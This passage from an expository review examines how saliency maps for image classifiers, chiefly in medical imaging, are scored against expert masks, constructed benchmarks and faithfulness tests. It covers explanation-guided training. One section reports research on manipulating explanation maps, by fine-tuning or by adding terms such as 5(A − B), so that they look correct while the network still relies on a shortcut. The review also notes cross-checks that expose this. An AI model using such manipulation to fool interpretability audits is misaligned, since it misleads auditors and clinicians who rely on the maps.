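4. Once Dice is above 0.9, use an optimizer to remove as many of the remaining pixels as possible while keeping Dice high.

This test does not involve an expert. If the network had outlined the spleen by mistake, the pixels kept by a good map would lead the network to outline the spleen again. Keeping the entire slice would give a perfect Dice score, so Hasany and colleagues also report the number of retained pixels relative to the size of the object.

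| Images | Dice with the network's original output | Retained pixels relative to the object |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial images of clothing | 0.965 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Abdominal CT, U-Net | 0.797 | 11.43 |

In photographs, the network could largely reproduce its outline of an object from about a fifth as many pixels as the object contained, often those along the object's edge. On CT scans, it needed more than eleven times as many pixels as the organ contained, perhaps because neighbouring organs have similar textures and the surroundings help to tell them apart.

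Both kinds of map would score low against an expert's organ mask. A region that contains the whole organ and is 11.43 times as large has a Dice of 2/(1 + 11.43) = 0.16 with the organ. A region inside the object and 0.22 times as large has a Dice of 0.36. These illustrations use averages, and the ratio was much higher for small organs than for large ones, but they show that Dice can give nearly opposite results when the reference changes.

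The method's advantage over its competitors is partly built in, because its optimizer maximizes the same Dice score used to evaluate it. Also, when the retained area is shaped like the liver, the border between tissue and the blacked-out surroundings outlines the region the network is supposed to find, and the network may follow that border instead of the anatomy. Finally, the test shows only that the retained pixels are sufficient, and another set might have worked just as well.

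### Images built around a known rule

Overlap is stronger evidence for an explanation when researchers build the images and know which region decides the label. Kim and colleagues built black images of 64 × 64 pixels that could contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, all in random positions. Since any of these could be absent, there were 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. They labelled the images by a rule, such as "1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0", and trained a network on them. They also checked that the network had learned the rule.

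They then tested the network on new images of every combination. Some combinations differ only in whether the small box is present. If the output changes with the box and never with the letter, the network relies on the box and ignores the letter. This is in effect a deletion test that needs no filler, because an image without the box is a normal image.

Two of the seven rules depended on a single object and five on several. For the single-object rules, most saliency methods placed more than half of their saliency on the right object on average, except plain gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. For the multi-object rules, the averages mostly fell below one half. Only one method succeeded on every relevant combination for a multi-object rule, and it did so for only one of the five.

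Integrated gradients, one of the better methods, would mislead a user because it highlighted practically every object in the image, whichever rule the network followed. The large box sometimes looked the most important even when the network ignored it. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method scored far below one half on its worst combination, even for the single-object rules.

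In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) used rendered scenes of coloured shapes on a grey surface. The network answered questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the reference mask contained only the object the question was about. The same scene therefore has a different mask for each question, and a method that always highlights the most conspicuous object does badly.

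They used two scores, mass in mask and one that equals Dice when the saliency map is thresholded to match the mask's area. The network answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. On these questions, mean mass in mask was 0.85 for layer-wise relevance propagation, 0.71 for integrated gradients, 0.58 for guided backpropagation and 0.49 for plain gradients. Grad-CAM and deconvolution were by far the worst.

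These are best-case figures, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the same masks. The choice mattered a lot for integrated gradients, whose score fell to 0.27 with the usual black baseline.

Arras and colleagues didn't verify the network's reasoning as Kim and colleagues did, but their design provides strong evidence that the network relies on the target object. Colours are random, so a network that reliably names the colour of a sphere must have got it from the sphere. When they repeated the evaluation with colour questions alone, the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02. The mask can still be too narrow, because the network has to tell the target apart from the other shapes, so some saliency on those shapes may be justified.

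### A pixel that matters but says nothing about the label

Even in constructed images, a network can use a different region from the one that carries the label. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) designed the *XAI-TRIS* benchmark around suppressor variables, which are features that are unrelated to the label but help a model remove noise from features that are related to it.

A simple example has four equally common X-rays with two pixels each. A lesion adds 1 to the brightness of the lesion pixel. A stronger exposure, which is unrelated to disease, adds 1 to the brightness of both pixels.

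| X-ray | Lesion pixel | Background pixel | Lesion pixel minus background pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, weak exposure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, strong exposure | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diseased, weak exposure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diseased, strong exposure | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The background pixel is 0 in half of the healthy X-rays and half of the diseased ones, so a model using it alone does no better than chance. A model using only the lesion pixel can classify three of the four X-rays correctly, because a value of 1 can mean either healthy or diseased. A model that subtracts the background pixel from the lesion pixel and classifies any result above 0.5 as diseased gets all four right.

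This model gives the lesion pixel a weight of 1 and the background pixel a weight of −1. If a researcher deletes the background pixel by setting it to 0, the healthy X-ray with strong exposure scores 1, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A faithful map must therefore highlight the background pixel. A radiologist's mask would contain only the lesion pixel, so a map of the weights' absolute values has a mass in mask of 0.5. A map that left out the background pixel would have a mass in mask of 1, even though it would omit half of the calculation.

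Clark and colleagues, by contrast, count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. They therefore treat any saliency on a suppressor as an error, and they object that faithfulness tests reward this error. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes the same view and tries to reduce such saliency.

Their definition makes sense for a scientist who uses a network to discover signs of a disease, because highlighted background could lead them to look for a sign that doesn't exist. It doesn't suit an auditor, though. If a hospital's new scanner changed the background but not the lungs, the model in the example would start to make mistakes, and an auditor would have had no warning from a map that omitted the background pixel.

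Each image in the benchmark contained one or two shapes made of four blocks, and the networks had to tell the shapes apart or judge how they were combined. In one version the background was pure noise. In another, the researchers smoothed the noise so that pixels beside a shape resembled the noise inside it and could act as suppressors. The 16 saliency methods scored worse on the smoothed backgrounds in most cases, which may be partly because the networks used the background. In the simplest task, a linear classifier was right 89.7% of the time on pure noise and 100% on smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter on the smoothed backgrounds. It could hardly have done so well without subtracting the noise, so some of the saliency outside the shapes was probably faithful.

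Clark and colleagues also found that a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods on two of the tasks with smoothed backgrounds. Smooth noise has few edges, so the filter finds the shape easily without using the network.

### Artificial lesions in real scans

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, applied this approach to medical images. They took brain MRI slices from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions resembled white matter hyperintensities, bright spots that become more common with age. Each slice contained either all round or all irregular lesions, and the network had to classify each slice by lesion shape.

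The score again equaled Dice at an area-matched threshold. On 2,371 slices that every network had classified correctly, each method's results ranged from very good to very poor. This spread is a concern for clinics, where a doctor looks at one patient's map rather than an average.

Some of the maps may have scored poorly even though they correctly showed what the network used. All the lesions in a slice have the same type of shape, so a network could examine one and ignore the rest. It could also rely on the edges, since you can't tell from the inside of a lesion whether its outline is round. The mask, however, contains every pixel of every lesion. Oliveira and colleagues know where the information is, which an expert's outline can't guarantee, but they didn't verify which part of it each network used. Their example maps did tend to miss some of the lesions.

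The network's earlier training also affected the scores. Among equally accurate networks, maps from those first trained on brain scans scored higher than maps from those first trained on ordinary photographs. *EXACT*, a benchmarking platform that includes these scans, reports the same finding (2024). The difference could mean that the saliency methods explain some networks better than others, or that the networks relied on different pixels.

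Oliveira and colleagues avoided expert annotations. They argue that experts may overlook a real sign of disease or mark something irrelevant, so a correct map may be judged wrong. They still regard tests on annotated scans as a useful complement, because artificial lesions simplify the task. Doctors have no reason to sort lesions into round and irregular. The researchers chose that task because they couldn't define a correct explanation for a healthy brain.

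Rankings don't carry over reliably even from one artificial benchmark to another. Guided backpropagation was among the better methods on the coloured shapes but among the weaker on the letters and boxes. Grad-CAM did badly on the shapes but reasonably well on the single-object rules. Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients did comparatively well on both benchmarks, although integrated gradients needed the right baseline.

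Failure on the benchmark is probably a better guide to how a method will perform on medical images than success is. If a method can't show which of two boxes a small network relies on, there is little reason to trust it with a chest X-ray, where ribs, tubes and several diseases overlap. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a rough upper limit on performance in realistic settings. A method that passes is worth trying on the hospital's own classifier, but it still needs deletion or occlusion tests there, because the benchmark network learned from different images and may rely on different features.

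## Training models to raise the overlap

If a classifier's saliency maps miss the lesion, its developer can retrain it so that the maps agree better with expert masks. The overlap usually rises, but this is weak evidence that the classifier now relies on the lesion, because the developer trained it to produce maps that match the masks.

### How a map enters the loss

A network learns by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that grows with its errors. Explanation-guided training adds a second term:

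L = L_class + λ · L_map

L_class penalizes wrong labels, L_map penalizes an unwanted saliency map, and λ sets the weight of L_map. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* reports a clear trade-off between λ and the quality of the explanations.

The simplest L_map penalizes saliency outside the mask. If Sᵢ is the saliency of pixel i, and Mᵢ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside, then

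L_map = Σ (1 − Mᵢ)Sᵢ²

A pixel on a chest tube with a saliency of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the loss, while the same saliency on the pneumothorax adds nothing. A developer who wants the map to fill the mask can use 1 minus the graded version of Dice as the loss instead.

A consistency term in the training loss doesn't require human-marked masks. The software flips an X-ray, computes a saliency map for the flipped image, and compares it with the flipped map of the original X-ray. Differences between the two maps increase the loss. A model whose maps always highlight the chest tube incurs no penalty, because the tube flips with the image.

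Models that answer in words can learn from a reward that includes the share of saliency inside a marked box. The model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

L_class acts on the output for the training images, and L_map acts on the map. Neither term measures how the output would change without the lesion. *Expert-Guided Explainable Few-Shot Learning with Active Sample Selection for Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes classifiers trained to bring their Grad-CAM maps closer to expert lesion masks. These classifiers had higher accuracy and a higher IoU with the masks than the comparison models. The gain in accuracy is informative, but the higher IoU mainly shows that the training achieved its target.

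### The same output with a different map

Suppose a classifier's score is y = T, where T is the brightness of one pixel on a chest tube. Its gradient map is 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else, so none of its saliency lies on the pneumothorax. Suppose also that two neighbouring pixels inside the pneumothorax, A and B, are equally bright in every X-ray. Another classifier calculates

y = T + 5(A − B)

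Since A − B is always 0, the two classifiers give every X-ray the same score. But the second one's gradient has a size of 5 at both A and B and 1 at T, so the map's mass in mask is 10/11 = 0.91. If the software rescales each map to a maximum of 1, the mask penalty falls from 1 to 0.04. The second classifier still relies on the tube as much as the first, since blacking out T reduces its score to 0 and replacing both A and B with the same grey leaves the score unchanged.

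Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version of this result. For any classifier, someone can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps. The data fix the network's outputs only for images like those in the data, but a gradient also depends on the outputs for slightly different images, including ones that no scanner would produce.

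A year earlier, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, had shown that ordinary fine-tuning can do this. They fine-tuned three networks that classify photographs into 1,000 classes, adding a term to the loss that depended on the saliency map. In one version, the term was the mean squared difference between the map and a fixed target region, such as the border of the image. A developer could use a lesion mask as the target instead. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM. They counted a manipulation as successful on a photograph if the new map was close enough to the target.

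| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Maps moved successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 72.4% | 71.5% | 89.2% |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 74.2% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 73.7% | 81.8% |

The networks might also have changed what they relied on. Heo and colleagues checked this with a removal test on a DenseNet121 that they had manipulated differently, by suppressing the pixels its map had originally ranked highest. Removing pixels in the order of the original map affected the manipulated network almost exactly as it had affected the original one. Removing them in the order of the new map did less damage than removing them at random. The manipulated network evidently still relied on much the same regions, and the new map misidentified them.

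These experiments show that this can happen, but not how often it does when a developer uses masks in good faith. They also suggest that checking a second saliency method is a partial safeguard. When Heo and colleagues moved ResNet50's Grad-CAM maps to the border, only 0.8% of its maps from layer-wise relevance propagation moved there too, so comparing the two methods would have exposed the change. When they instead trained against layer-wise relevance propagation, 83.2% of that method's maps moved, but so did 42.1% of the Grad-CAM maps and 81.1% of the gradient maps.

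Training on overlap also makes a high score weaker evidence that a map is faithful. In the earlier example, where 70% of faithful maps and 10% of unrelated ones had high overlap, a high score increased the probability of faithfulness from 0.50 to 0.875. If training raises the two rates to 95% and 80%, a high score increases that probability only to 0.54.

### Masks and performance on new data

If mask-based training makes a classifier use the right evidence, the classifier should perform better when a shortcut stops working. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They expected better maps to accompany better generalization, and built three tasks in which a shortcut predicted the label during training but pointed to the wrong label in the test.

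- In artificial images, the network had to tell one cross from two. A small marker in a bottom corner gave away the answer, and in the test the markers swapped corners.
- For enlarged hearts, 90% of the positive training X-rays came from one hospital collection and 10% from another. The test reversed these shares. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, because earlier work had found that networks often used the patient's shoulder.
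- For pneumonia, 90% of the positive training X-rays had one view (taken from the front or from behind), and the test reversed the views. The masks were boxes around the pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues compared five ways of using the masks. GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalize gradients outside the mask, so they act on a saliency map. Activation difference instead shuffles the pixels outside the mask and penalizes any difference between the network's internal activations for the shuffled and intact images. The adversarial method has the same goal but uses a second network trained to tell the two sets of activations apart. As a control, the researchers trained a network only on images with shuffled backgrounds.

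On the artificial images, the ordinary network learned the marker and got every test case wrong, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0. The mask-based penalties moved saliency away from the marker and raised both overlap and AUC. On the X-rays, overlap and AUC did not rise together. The table gives averages over ten training runs. The IoU comes from occlusion maps, which Viviano and colleagues cut to the same area as the mask.

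| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: IoU | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled backgrounds only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Right for the Right Reasons | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

For hearts, the network with the best AUC had the lowest IoU. For pneumonia, activation difference raised the AUC from 0.20, far worse than guessing, to 0.68, but halved the IoU. Higher overlap didn't guarantee better performance either. When the two hospitals contributed equally to both classes, GradMask raised the IoU for hearts from 0.49 to 0.53, but the AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.94.

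A likely reason is that the shortcut in the X-rays, the view, changes the appearance of the whole chest, including the part inside the box. A network can therefore concentrate on the box and still use the view. The marker in the artificial images was outside the mask, so a penalty on saliency there could discourage the network from using it.

The heart results also give some evidence that masks can change what a network relies on. Occlusion maps are computed from changes in the network's output, so they're harder to alter without altering its behaviour. With activation difference, the maps' IoU with the central circle rose from 0.41 to 0.62. The circle is a crude reference, though, so the rise shows only that the network relied less on the edges of the X-ray, not that it measured the heart.

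Viviano and colleagues came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose overfitting. They acknowledge that they used small samples and large, deliberate shifts, and that other settings might show a stronger relationship.

### Better localization without a clear gain in faithfulness

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, published in October 2026, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues measured faithfulness directly. Their classifier sorted 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients into three types of tumour. They divided the patients into five groups, or folds, and tested on each fold in turn, so that no patient's slices appeared in both training and test data. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) found that allowing one patient's slices to fall in different folds raised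 balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the three types) on the same slices by three to five percentage points.

Akter and colleagues compared ordinary training with a consistency method that uses no tumour masks. For each slice, the loss is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)]

Here sᵢᵢ is the similarity between the transformed map of slice i and the map of the transformed slice. The other sᵢⱼ compare the transformed map with maps of other slices, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. With two slices and similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.37. If the network gave both slices the same central blob, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when maps are specific to each slice and move with it. Tumours differ between slices and move when a slice is flipped, which may be why overlap rose without any masks.

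| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass in mask | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localization scores rose, but the faithfulness scores did not change consistently. The overall score for region removal, which deletes whole patches of the image instead of single pixels, did not change. For meningiomas, insertion got worse (0.96 to 0.90) while region removal improved (0.44 to 0.53). The pattern reversed for gliomas, where insertion improved (0.81 to 0.92) and region removal got slightly worse (0.42 to 0.39).

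The overall changes in insertion and deletion are no larger than the variation between folds, so the results don't establish that faithfulness stayed the same either. The comparison is also between two different networks, and if one is less affected by missing pixels, its deletion score will be worse even if its maps are just as accurate. Deleting random pixels from the images given to each network would have helped to separate this effect from a difference in the maps' accuracy. Akter and colleagues used a single dataset, network design, saliency method and random seed, and didn't measure consistency, which the added term was meant to improve.

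Another known problem with the dataset is that a model can reach high accuracy on it without any information about the tumour itself, as Wallis and Buvat (2022) showed in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*. They suggest that the choice of slice reveals the label, because radiologists selected the slices. Li and Oluwadare found a similar pattern when they tested 44 trained networks on altered slices. Balanced accuracy was about 0.80 to 0.93 with only the tissue outside the tumour and 0.36 to 0.48 with only the tumour, compared with 0.33 for guessing. They caution that such images are very unlike the training data. A blanked-out tumour may also leave a hole that reveals its size and position.

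Even so, these classifiers probably use some evidence from outside the tumour. Akter and colleagues' ordinary network was 94.87% accurate on pituitary tumours, although only 3.21% of its saliency lay on the tumour. Such a map could be faithful, and training that moved its saliency onto the tumour without changing what the network relies on would make it less faithful.

### Rewarding a model for looking in the right place

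In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the most promising evidence that training on overlap can change what a model relies on. They trained a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 8,000 images with questions, answers and boxes around the relevant area. The images were mostly everyday photographs, documents and charts. Each answer's reward was one point for being correct, plus one for following the required format, plus the mass in mask of its saliency map.

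The map estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the words of the answer through the model's written reasoning. A version of the map that leaves out the reasoning step did better than most other methods in deletion tests on a smaller version of the model. But those tests used the original model, which had not been trained with rewards for where its saliency fell.

| Model | Mass in mask | Pointing game |
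|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.26% | 24.49% |
| After supervised training on worked examples | 23.65% | 29.04% |
| Vision-R1 (similar training, no saliency reward) | 25.32% | 32.58% |
| Saliency-R1 | 30.08% | 38.63% |

Vision-R1 accounts for more than half of the rise on both scores, so much of the improvement doesn't require a reward for overlap.

Gong and colleagues tested whether reliance had changed by adding noise inside the boxes (the foreground) or outside them (the background) and measuring accuracy. Without noise, the original model scored 70.8% and Saliency-R1 scored 74.4%. The column labels in their results appear to be mixed up, because as printed they show heavier noise reducing accuracy less than lighter noise. The table below assumes that the columns alternate between foreground and background.

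| Noise | Accuracy lost by the original model | Accuracy lost by Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter, foreground | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
| Lighter, background | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Heavier, foreground | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Heavier, background | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

Gong and colleagues conclude that Saliency-R1 relies more on the foreground, and the foreground results support this. Saliency-R1 started with higher accuracy, which left more room for a drop, but with foreground noise its accuracy fell below the original model's. They also state that background noise reduced Saliency-R1's accuracy less, but their figures don't show this. Saliency-R1 lost more accuracy than the original model at one noise level and the same amount at the other, even with the columns as printed.

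The noise test is better evidence than the overlap scores because it changes the image and records the model's answers. However, it compares Saliency-R1 only with the original model, so supervised training or the reward for correct answers could have increased the use of the foreground without the saliency reward. Running the same test on a model trained identically except for the saliency reward would show whether that reward made a difference.

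Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of the saliency reward. They trained a version on that reward alone, with no points for correct answers. Its average accuracy on nine benchmarks was only 0.6% below that of the full version and about two points above that of the model that had only supervised training. A reward that changed only the saliency map would be unlikely to produce this gain. The method may also be less open to a trick like the 5(A − B) term, because it raises the probability of whole answers and doesn't adjust the weights along the gradient of the map itself. But better answers still don't show that the map correctly describes how the model reached them.

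### Separating the map from the model

Some newer work uses better controls in training experiments. *Where Not to Learn* (2026) compares mask-aligned training with two controls that use the same masks only to alter the training images, for example by removing the background. Access to masks alone therefore can't explain a difference between mask-aligned training and the controls. The paper also calculates the pointing game with saliency methods not used in training, to check that a change isn't confined to one kind of map.

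*Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) takes another approach, using boxes during training without directly optimizing the Grad-CAM map it later evaluates. In its chest X-ray example, the share of saliency inside the radiologist's box rose from 0.23 to 0.40. But both networks classified the X-ray correctly, so the example doesn't show whether they differed in how much they relied on the boxed region.

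*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) makes that difference measurable. It places items of clothing on unrelated photographic backgrounds and adds shortcuts that match the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the evaluation images, the shortcut matches the label only 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. A network that still relies on the shortcut will lose accuracy on these images, even if training has moved every saliency map onto the clothing.
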